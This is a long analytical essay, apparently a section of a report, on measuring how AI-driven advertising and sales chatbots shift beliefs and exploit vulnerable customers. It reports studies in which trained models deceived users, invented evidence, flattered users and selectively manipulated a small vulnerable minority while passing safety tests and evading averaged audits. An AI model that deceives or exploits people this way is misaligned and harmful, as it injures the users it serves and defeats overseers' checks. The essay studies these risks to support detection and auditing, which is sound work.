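In the best-known cases of an industry's marketing changing factual beliefs, the size of the effect is hard to measure. Tobacco companies spent decades publicly disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer, but there was no randomly chosen comparison group that didn't see their campaign, so it is uncertain how much of the public's doubt they caused. The same is true of oil companies' advertising about climate change.

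Researchers have measured the effect of owning one kind of product, stocks, much better. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) studied 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters, beginning about six weeks before the 2015 election. They gave a randomly chosen group Israeli or Palestinian stocks, or vouchers to buy them, worth about $50 or $100. These voters had incentives to follow the prices and decide each week whether to trade, for up to seven weeks. The others received nothing to trade, and no one received a political message.

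In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, and 25% voted for left-wing parties, which favoured restarting them. Among those with stocks, the right-wing share was 4 to 5 percentage points lower and the left-wing share was 4 to 6 points higher. The groups' voting intentions still differed a year later.

People with stocks may have had a financial motive, because peace initiatives tend to raise share prices. But the effect was at least as strong among participants whose stocks had been sold before election day. They also expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. Jha and Shayo interpret the result as evidence that people learned from following the market and reconsidered the economic risks of conflict.

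A similar experiment in England moved views in a different direction. People who invested in stocks over six weeks moved to the right on questions such as merit and personal responsibility, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020).

The two experiments show that a commercial product can change political views without any political message. Stocks are unusual, though, because their prices respond to political news, and the Israeli participants were also paid to pay attention. Trading apps come close to those conditions, but products like toothpaste do not. The experiments also tested owning and trading a product rather than advertising it. And if participants learned something true about the cost of conflict, they might endorse the change in their views, so even a large effect on public views would not prove manipulation.

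### What happened when political ads disappeared

If advertising easily changed views on public questions, political ads should do so. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested this on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a random group on each platform and replaced them with other ads. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the political ads that campaigns had targeted at people on a list, visitors to their websites, or people similar to them.

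Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week. After the election, the researchers compared the groups on political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, participation, opinion of Donald Trump, turnout and vote choice. They found no significant effect on any of these after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

The result is precise for many outcomes. The confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, polarization or trust in the election. By comparison, college graduates in the study scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on knowledge than other participants.

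The ads could have had a larger effect on votes. Allcott and colleagues estimated that, across Facebook users who leaned towards either party, the ads gave each person's own party 20 extra net votes per 1,000 people, with a range from minus 2 to 42. A switch from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes. The upper end would be enough to decide a close election if only one party advertised, but here the two parties' gains would largely have offset each other.

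This is evidence against the idea that a system good at selling things must also be powerful in politics, because the same company's delivery system served both commercial and political ads. But only 26% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and most went to people who already supported the party. The experiment also covered only the final weeks of an intensely reported race, when few people were still undecided. It took place before campaigns had large language models that could write ads or hold conversations, so it is a baseline for older advertising, not an upper limit on how persuasive campaigns using those models could be.

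### One chatbot and three subjects

Google DeepMind has tested conversational persuasion on products and politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was how far they supported a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, they stated a preference between two invented supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

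- **Cards:** they read information cards that favoured one side.
- **AI with a goal:** they talked to a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to promote one side without inventing facts or deceiving them.
- **AI told to manipulate:** they talked to a chatbot that had the same kind of goal and an instruction to use manipulative tactics.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and received two requests to act on it. One was to do something that cost no money, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser. The other was to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest it in the funds they had chosen, or give it up for a trial of the supplement.

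The researchers counted a switch when someone who started on the other side moved to the promoted one. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
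| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed many more views than the cards did on policy and finance. Changes in what people did with their money were smaller, and only the change in finance was statistically significant. On policy, the AI also raised the share of people who signed a petition from 34% to about 40%.

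Only the policy experiments measured views on public questions. The finance and health experiments measured choices between products, so they are closer to sales tests. They did not test, for instance, whether people now held false beliefs about what supplements do. The study measured all outcomes right after the conversation, so it cannot show whether any changes lasted.

The ranking of the three subjects depends heavily on the cards. Akbulut and colleagues also counted people who started out neutral or leaning towards the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Compared with the cards, the manipulative AI multiplied the odds of this by 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health. But finance had the smallest share of people who moved that far with the manipulative AI, at 49%, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. The increase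 in odds was largest in finance because its cards moved only 17% of people that far, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards on medical subjects. Results varied by country too, with the largest differences between India and the other two countries.

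### Manipulative tactics and their success

The researchers used another language model to check each chatbot response in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the AI given only a goal. Yet the two AIs were about equally successful at changing views on policy.

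People changed their views less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The AI may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that these appeals backfire.

The counts are uncertain. The checking model matched experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched ordinary human raters on only 57% of a set chosen for its difficult cases.

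Manipulative instructions did make the AI more persuasive in health, where 55% of people switched supplements, compared with 41% when the AI had only a goal. A company that counted manipulative phrases in its sales chats could worry about tactics that have no effect, or overlook a very persuasive system that uses few such phrases, so it would need to measure the effect on customers separately.

### Inferring political power from commercial success

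*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the research, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The experiments support the narrower claim that the size of a model's effect on one subject is a poor guide to its size on another. The AI's advantage over the cards differed greatly even between finance and health, which both involved choosing a product.

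One warning sign would be that as models get better at persuading people on one subject, they also get better at it on another. Suppose three versions of a model increase sales of a sponsored product by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, and change the views of 2, 4 and 6 people in 100 on a policy question. The effect on policy views is always much smaller, but it grows as the effect on sales grows. A study that tests only one version cannot detect this pattern or rule it out.

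These results therefore do not test the premise that persuasive skill carries over between subjects. A direct test would train a copy of a language model on sales data, then have the original and the copy discuss the same policies with randomly assigned people. If the copy sold more but changed no more minds about policy than the original, its new skill would be specific to selling. If it also changed more minds, a rise in commercial persuasion would be an early sign of political risk. The test should include subjects the sales data did not cover, because a model trained to sell supplements might simply have learned more arguments about health.

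Until someone runs such a test, a large gain in sales persuasion is a reason to measure effects on political views, but poor evidence of what those effects are.

### A delayed belief survey

A holdout test already supplies two comparable groups, and asking both about their beliefs some months later would measure spillover. For the magnesium campaign, the survey could work as follows:

1. The platform keeps the company's ads away from the holdout group until the survey is over.
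2. Three to six months after the campaign, a polling firm surveys a random sample from both groups, including people who never clicked or bought. The invitation mentions neither the company nor the ads.
3. The survey asks about beliefs at the three further distances from the sale, using statements that the ads never made. Examples are whether doctors can be trusted about sleep, how well people think they sleep, and whether supplements need stricter rules.
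4. It also asks unrelated questions, such as views on railway spending or the population of Brazil.
5. The researchers publish their questions and planned analysis before they see any answers.

Asking people about things the ads never mentioned helps distinguish a changed belief from a remembered slogan. Someone who agrees that magnesium is "nature's sleep switch" may only recognize the phrase. If she has also become less willing to trust doctors, the effect has spread beyond the advertised claim.

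The unrelated questions test whether the groups are comparable. Magnesium ads cannot plausibly change anyone's estimate of Brazil's population, so a clear difference on that question would suggest that different kinds of people answered in each group. The difference could also be chance, a real risk when a survey asks many questions. For example, when Allcott and colleagues removed only the ads targeted using campaigns' own data, support for Trump appeared to rise, with a p-value of 0.007. The result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes, and removing all political ads had shown no such effect.

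Jha and Shayo's study is a good model for keeping the survey separate from the campaign. Participants answered the political questions in separate surveys and did not connect them with the stock trading, so they had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

If 30% of people normally agree with a statement, detecting a rise to 32% with 80% power takes about 8,200 answers from each group. That is expensive for one campaign, but a large platform could afford it. The survey would work best for beliefs that an ad spreads among everyone who sees it, and would almost certainly miss beliefs that only buyers adopt. If an ad wins 8 extra buyers per 10,000 people and all of them switch to agreeing, agreement rises by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 5 million answers per group. To study buyers, it would be better to give the product to randomly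 chosen people, as Jha and Shayo did with stocks.

Advertisers already run surveys with a holdout group, usually called brand-lift surveys, but for a different purpose. These surveys typically ask whether people remember the ad, know the brand, like it or intend to buy it. The questions come soon after the ad, when it is hard to distinguish a passing impression from a lasting belief. They cover only opinions of the brand, so a campaign could score very well even if it convinced thousands of people that they were ill. The surveys also seldom include unrelated questions that could reveal a faulty comparison between the groups.

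Even a well-designed survey of one campaign could miss beliefs that many companies spread together. If a hundred supplement brands each make people slightly more suspicious of doctors, each brand's effect may be too small for its own test to detect. A platform could measure the combined effect with a test like the political ad experiment, removing all supplement ads from a random group's feeds for a year and then comparing that group's beliefs with everyone else's.

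## Whether optimizers learn to manipulate individuals

Lift, carryover and belief surveys average results over many people, so they could all miss an optimizer that treats most customers fairly and manipulates a few. Language models make this selective manipulation easier because one model can write a different message for each customer based on what the customer has just said. The warning sign would be sales tactics that change with a person's vulnerability. Models have learned this behaviour from simulated users, and several commercial models show it when their instructions include a sales goal. There is no good public evidence yet that a sales optimizer has learned it from real customers.

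### Reaching, adapting and exploiting

Suppose a company sells an online Spanish course. It could treat people differently in three ways:

- **Reaching:** It shows its ads to people who have searched for flights to Madrid.
- **Adapting:** It tells a commuter that each lesson takes ten minutes, and tells a retired teacher that the course covers grammar in depth.
- **Exploiting:** It warns a man who has mentioned his divorce that people who stop learning end up alone.

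Adapting and exploiting both use personal information to change the message. The commuter gets a fact that matters to her, and it would still be a reason to buy if she knew why the company had picked it. The message to the divorced man works by frightening him about something the course can't fix, and it gives him no better reason to learn Spanish.

Some cases are harder to classify. If a customer tells a chatbot that money is tight, telling her about an instalment plan might help her or lead her into debt. One way to decide is to check what the chatbot would recommend if it had nothing to sell. Reaching people can also turn into exploiting them if the delivery system picks them because they are easy to fool.

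### Why exploitation can pay

An optimizer can exploit people even if everyone who built it would object. Suppose 2% of the people who talk to the Spanish course's sales chatbot are lonely. The chatbot can end its pitch with a plain summary of the course or the warning about ending up alone. The table shows invented purchase rates.

| Ending | Lonely people (2%) | Everyone else (98%) | All customers |
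|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary for everyone | 3% | 3% | 3.00% |
| Warning for everyone | 9% | 2% | 2.14% |
| Warning for lonely people only | 9% | 3% | 3.12% |

If the chatbot has to use the same ending for everyone, it sells more with the plain summary, because the warning puts most people off. If it can choose an ending for each person, it sells most by giving the warning only to lonely people. It can do this without a concept of loneliness, because training only has to link some feature of the conversation, such as a mention of divorce or a message sent at two in the morning, with the ending that sold more. The company sees little besides a 4% rise in sales.

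If the system already sorts conversations by the right feature, it needs only about 240 lonely people per ending to detect the difference with 80% power. That means about 24,000 customers in total. A system that had to search through many features would need more.

Sending everyone the same message therefore protects a vulnerable minority from a tactic that the majority dislikes, and personalization removes that protection. This is a reason to worry more about sales chatbots than about systems like AdLlama, which learned from click-through rates averaged over everyone who saw an ad.

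### Experiments with simulated users

The clearest demonstration comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the replies, and each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

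When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or turn violent. As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then changed the therapy-style chats so that most users were sensible and only a minority would reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions of this minority implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not present these users as gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

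Common safety tests did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings. But the assistant then began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

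The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a vulnerable group if the group's feedback rewards the exploitation. Its users and their ratings were simulated, so it doesn't measure how many real people give such feedback. A purchase is also a different signal from a good rating, since a frightened customer may buy from a chatbot she would rate poorly.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested selling directly, again with simulated users. They trained two small models to write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, using the pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. In their headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

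Both changes are smaller than the figures suggest. The sales figure means shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's pitch 56.3% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. The deception figure means the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about 3 more pitches in 1,024.

The 6.3% sales gain and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation come from different training methods. The first method raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the second raised sales by 5.9%. A judging model checked the pitches three times, and the whole rise to 2.60% comes from one of those checks.

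Other results in the same study are stronger. With a second set of simulated shoppers, described only by facts such as age and income, the same model's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with increases in all three checks. Real people also preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so their appeal was not limited to simulated shoppers. But the models did not tailor their pitches to particular shoppers. The study is evidence that pressure to sell can produce deception, but it did not test whether that pressure leads to manipulation of individuals.

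A later experiment found much larger increases in deception. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them almost entirely for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. The models were supposed to use only the evidence on record. With a stubborn juror, they invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. After training, they also invented more facts when trying to interest a simulated buyer in a house, a task they had not trained on.

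The amount of deception depended on the type of juror used in training. One model used false information in 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials after training with a stubborn one. The researchers trained separately for each type of juror, though, so this doesn't show a single model choosing its tactics to suit the person. Taking away reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the models then gained much less persuasive power.

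Optimization does not always have this effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of training towards a business goal changed the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. The prosecutors trained for 100 steps, and a shorter run may give a model too little time to learn which tactics work.

### Feedback from real users

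The best-known case of real users' feedback making a chatbot worse is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days, after users complained that the chatbot had become too flattering.

OpenAI blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said it believed these changes together weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also acknowledged giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

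According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the model's flattery. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had rated it well in A/B tests. Users' ratings had also helped cause the flattery.

The episode shows that ratings from real people can reward flattery strongly enough to change a major product, but not that the model flattered vulnerable people more than others. OpenAI described a change in the model's general personality, and the ratings concerned conversations, not purchases. The update also changed the chatbot's memory, which might help it adapt to each user, but OpenAI's explanation does not separate that effect from those of the update's other changes.

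*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test at Meta. The researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. About one reply in a thousand normally gets one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly for hearts got 28% more of them than a version not trained to attract them.

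That version also included "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so training had made the chatbot more likely to end conversations. Some users who typed nonsense got one farewell after another. The researchers had not intended this and found it partly by reading the replies.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The training may have worked best on lonely people, or warm language may suit emotional conversations. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to compare how the chatbot treated more and less vulnerable people in the same kind of conversation.

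Scam advertising gives more direct evidence that optimization can single out people who are easy to deceive. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about ads for scams and banned goods. According to the British consumer organization Which?, the documents show that Meta's users encountered 15 billion scam ads a day, and that Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. A Meta spokesman called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a selective view.

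The documents also note that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to Horwitz and Tham of Reuters. This happens because Meta's system tries to match ads to people's interests. It can treat a click on an ad for a fake investment scheme as a sign of interest, just like a click on an ad for a tent. But such a click may also be a sign that someone is easy to deceive, so the system can steer scams towards likely victims without anyone at Meta choosing to do that.

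This is evidence about which people Meta's system reaches, not evidence that it rewrote the ads to fit each person's weaknesses. To measure the harm from this kind of delivery, Meta would have to ignore clicks on suspected scams for a random group of users, then compare their losses with those of other users.

### What a personal message adds

The tailoring premium measures how much a company gains by writing a message for one person:

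tailoring premium = lift from a person's own message − lift from the best single message for everyone

A swap test can measure the tailoring premium, which is the gain from writing a message for each person instead of sending everyone the best single message. The tester randomly assigns people to get the message written for them, a message written for someone else, the best single message, or no message. Suppose that, compared with no message, people's own messages cause 6 extra purchases per 1,000, messages written for someone else cause 3, and the best single message causes 5. The tailoring premium is then 1 purchase per 1,000. Comparing people's own messages with those written for someone else would give 3, which overstates the premium.

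Comparing messages written for a person with messages swapped in from someone else can overstate the benefit of tailoring. The same system wrote both in the same style, but a swapped message can be worse than one with no tailoring at all. An ad about helping with Spanish homework, for example, is of little use to a customer without children. The difference of 3 between the two kinds of message combines a gain of 1 from a good fit with a loss of 2 from a bad one.

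Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found a similar pattern in appeals for charity. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both of their studies, while correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one.

The premium is also harder to measure than the effect of swapping. If 1% of people buy without any message, detecting the difference of 3 with 80% power takes about 25,000 people per group, while detecting the premium of 1 takes about 240,000. The tester should use earlier data to choose the best single message. Choosing it from the results of the same test would favour a message that did well by chance, making the premium look too small. Using a weak single message would make the premium look too large.

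Much of the disagreement about personalization may arise because studies make different comparisons. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the recipients were significantly more influential than untailored ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). These studies come close to measuring how much tailoring adds to a message's influence, but the result depends on how good the untailored messages were.

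The same review describes an experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information about its opponent, but the comparison was with human debaters who had no such information. GPT-4's advantage therefore doesn't measure the benefit of tailoring alone, because it also includes anything else that makes GPT-4 a better debater than a person.

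Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments on political persuasion, with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 issues. They found that personalization had small effects and that answers packed with information had larger ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also notes that some large studies found little benefit from personalization over a strong generic prompt.

These findings are compatible if personal information mainly makes up for a weak general message. A message that already contains many good facts leaves less to gain from tailoring. The subject may matter too, since the studies by Matz and colleagues covered topics such as exercise and charity. There are also few studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one that explicitly used personalization.

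A small average effect from tailoring is weak evidence against exploitation. Suppose tailoring causes 50 more purchases per 1,000 people among the most vulnerable 2% and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is then 1 more purchase per 1,000 people, which could also result from a slightly better message for everyone. Testers who can identify the vulnerable people in advance and study them separately need about 240 people per group to detect the effect, instead of 240,000.

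A model could become far more persuasive by giving everyone the same arguments, and the premium from personalizing messages would stay at zero. A small premium therefore doesn't mean that the messages are weak.

### Tactics that follow vulnerability

The most direct sign of individual manipulation is that a system uses harmful tactics more often with vulnerable people than with otherwise similar people. The closest test so far is *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined 15 language models acting as customer assistants:

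1. The researchers asked each model to choose between two options, with no sales goal. One scenario involved an airline customer who could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher.
2. They then told the model to get the customer to take the option it had not recommended.
3. They added a sentence to the customer's message, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or its opposite.
4. Two other models judged whether each reply pushed the chosen option and whether it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure.

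In the airline example, one model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When told to promote the voucher, it advised the customer to take the voucher because money was tight.

The researchers measured targeting as

targeting = rise in exploitation among vulnerable customers − rise in exploitation among the others

where each rise is the rate with the sales goal minus the rate without it. If exploitation rises from 5% to 25% for customers who are short of money and from 5% to 15% for customers who are not, targeting is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second rise matters because a chatbot can also use a comfortable customer's situation against him, for example by saying that he can easily afford an upgrade.

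Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they had been told to sell, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. With a plain sales instruction, targeting by the nine open models averaged 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. These averages rose to 15.8 and 11.6 when the instruction offered the models points for success and told them to consider what the customer wanted and feared.

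The models did not exploit every weakness. They targeted customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to ask for advice made no clear difference. For GPT-5.4-mini, targeting of money trouble was −6.7 points, meaning the sales goal added less exploitation among customers who were short of money than among others. In one reply, it advised a customer with little money not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly pushed the chosen option at all. A sales goal therefore need not make a model target vulnerable customers, at least when the goal comes from an instruction.

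The models in this test had not learned from sales, so the results show how they already tended to behave, not what optimization would add. The customers were invented, each conversation had one reply, and the researchers did not measure whether the tactics would work on real people. DeepMind's experiments give reason not to assume they would, because the number of manipulative cues was a poor guide to how many people changed their minds.

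Customers may not notice that they are being manipulated. Jiang, Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

Audits that measure only the average rate of manipulation may also miss harm to a vulnerable minority. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's customers are vulnerable, and it manipulates 30% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It manipulates about 0.7% of customers overall, and would pass an audit with a limit of 1%.

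The sales chatbot Javo shows how an optimizer could learn to manipulate individuals. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that Javo learned from 4.6 million real commercial conversations, partly by favouring replies that came before a booking or another step towards a sale. In a randomized trial on 100 websites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%, and returns and complaints did not increase. Auditors who read a sample of 2,000 conversations found banned pressure tactics in 0.01% of its replies.

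Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and no independent reviewer checked the statistics. Even if every figure is right, the audit can't rule out targeting of vulnerable customers. If 2% of customers were vulnerable, the sample contained only about 40 of their conversations, and there are no separate trial results for them. A reply that used a customer's anxiety to press for a booking also might not have counted as a violation, because the banned tactics were false scarcity, false urgency and invented social proof.

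A better audit would run the matched-customer test on a sales model before and after it trains on sales data, with the same products and prices. If the model targets vulnerable customers more as its sales lift grows, it is probably learning to exploit them. The auditor should also compare returns and regret between vulnerable customers and others, because a change in wording may not affect what people buy.

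This test can give false alarms. Chatbots should treat vulnerable people differently in some ways, for example by explaining more to someone who knows little about insurance. Sympathetic replies also sound a lot like exploitative ones, since both mention the customer's troubles. When Jiang, Li and colleagues trained models to detect exploitation from the customer's message and the reply, the best was right 83% of the time. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

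The detectors also missed more exploitation when customers were vulnerable, and they did much worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training data. An auditor faces the same problem, because an optimizer may respond to a cue that nobody thought to test, such as spelling mistakes or the time of day.

An auditor could look for such cues by comparing how the chatbot treated customers who later cancelled, complained or regretted their purchases with how it treated similar customers who were satisfied. This requires conversations and purchase records for the same people, which outsiders seldom have.

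## Who can see these signs

Platforms hold most of the records needed to detect these signs and show outsiders very little of that data. Measuring lift takes random assignment and purchase records. Working out how much of a rise in lift came from better messages rather than better delivery also requires knowing who was in the audience and which message each person saw. Measuring carryover takes purchase records for months after the ad stops, and measuring belief spillover takes survey answers from both the people assigned to see the ad and the control group. Detecting manipulation of individuals requires reading the messages and knowing which recipients were vulnerable.

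### Seven observers

The table shows what each observer can normally obtain.

| Observer | Random assignment | Message each person saw | Audience | Purchases | Later beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Yes | Yes, for ads it delivers | Yes | What sellers report to it | Rarely |
| Advertiser | For its own emails, otherwise through the platform | Its own originals, not always the AI's versions | Totals by age and sex | Its own sales | Rarely |
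| Measurement firm | Usually by region | No | No | Its clients' sales | No |
| Academic partner | If the platform agrees | If the platform agrees | If the platform agrees | If the platform agrees | Yes, by survey |
| Regulator | Existing tests, on demand | Existing records, on demand | Existing records, on demand | Existing records, on demand | Only by commissioning a survey |
| Independent auditor | What the platform provides | What the platform provides | What the platform provides | What the platform provides | No |
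| User | No | Only their own | No | Only their own | Only their own |

Only the platform comes close to having a full row of data. Meta can run holdouts on tens of thousands of live campaigns at once, as Wernerfelt and colleagues showed, and it knows which ads it sent to whom. Its purchase data come from sellers' websites and apps, so it seldom learns about returns or regret. It usually lacks data on people's later beliefs because it would have to ask about them and has little reason to. If a company hasn't asked whether its ads have made people more suspicious of doctors, inspectors can't find out from its files.

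The platform's record of its own choices can also be incomplete. Kopp points out that some systems now classify a person in the moment, act on the guess and discard it. An investigator who asks why a chatbot frightened one customer and not another might find both replies on file but no record of the guesses behind them.

Advertisers know their own sales, but they are losing track of what their ads say. In November 2026, Liz DeAngelis of the marketing agency Brainlabs warned that if Meta keeps generating and altering a campaign's ads, the results may improve without the brand learning which change improved them. Rijo (2026), in *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*, reports that her example was Muse Image, an image model that Meta plans to add to its advertising tools. Meta's developer page lists personalizing images for each user among the model's uses.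 DeAngelis argues that the lessons from such a campaign stay with Meta, so the brand can't apply them on TikTok or in its next campaign. She would still try the tool on a small part of a campaign, with a clear comparison.

Her post is a column without campaign data, and an agency paid to run campaigns has an interest in keeping such decisions away from Meta. But the problem she describes is worse for safety than for marketing, because an advertiser that doesn't know what its ads said can't notice when they begin to exploit people's fears.

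Measurement firms such as Haus pool tests from many clients, so they can find patterns that no single advertiser would. However, their data covers only clients who chose to run tests. A firm that works without the ad platform usually compares sales in regions where an ad runs with sales in regions where it doesn't, so it knows the total sales in each region but not who saw the ad.

Academics who work with a platform can fill nearly the whole row, including beliefs, as long as the platform wants the study. Allcott and colleagues could survey people whose political ads had disappeared only because Meta agreed to remove the ads. Michael Wagner, the political scientist who served as independent observer of the wider election project, described the arrangement as independence by permission. Some researchers are also Meta employees, including several who studied divergent delivery. Contracts can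 protect the right to publish results, and Meta had no right to block publication of the delivery experiments, but researchers still need the platform's agreement to start a study. The two large collections of Facebook holdout tests end in early 2020, and nobody outside Meta can extend them to the years when language models began to write ads.

A user doesn't know what the same chatbot told her neighbour or whether she would have bought the product anyway. In the bookshop experiment, only about a fifth of people under strong persuasion noticed any bias. Users therefore mostly complain about tactics they can recognize, which are the less worrying ones.

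### Ad libraries and private chats

The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 39, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires these services to keep a public, searchable library of ads. Each entry must show the ad's content, the company behind it, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The entry must stay up for a year after the ad last ran.

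Some companies fought this duty. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, Amazon won a court order delaying its obligation to publish information about its advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order. The courts also rejected porn sites' requests for a similar delay.

For the magnesium tablets, a library entry might show the ad's text, its target audience of women over 40 in Spain, and its reach of 300,000 people. It would not show how many of those people bought the tablets or what a holdout group did. But reach is the denominator of lift per person, so if the company announced that the ad had won it 240 extra customers, anyone could work out that the lift was 8 per 10,000. Researchers can also use a library to count how many supplement ads appeal to fear each year, although these counts don't show how many people the ads persuade.

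Ads that change from person to person are hard to record in an ad library. If a system writes 300,000 versions of an ad, the platform could publish all of them or a single template. Article 39 doesn't mention ads that vary in this way.

The signs are even harder to see in private chats. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) appeared on 31 August, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* says OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the new duties for ChatGPT. OpenAI will then need a library of the ads that ChatGPT shows in the EU. Article 39 forbids including personal data about the people who saw an ad, and the conversation around an ad is full of such data. But the persuasion may happen in that conversation. A library that listed only the bookshop's sponsored titles would have missed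 the chatbots' sales talk.

The duty normally doesn't apply to a shop's own sales chatbot, because the shop has too few users and nobody is paying it to display an ad. After the customer closes the chat window, the only copy of the sales pitch may be in the logs of the shop or its software supplier.

Meanwhile, platforms have ended some older forms of access for researchers. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later. Neither tool measured the effects of ads, but both let researchers study the platforms without asking permission for each project.

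### Researcher access in Europe

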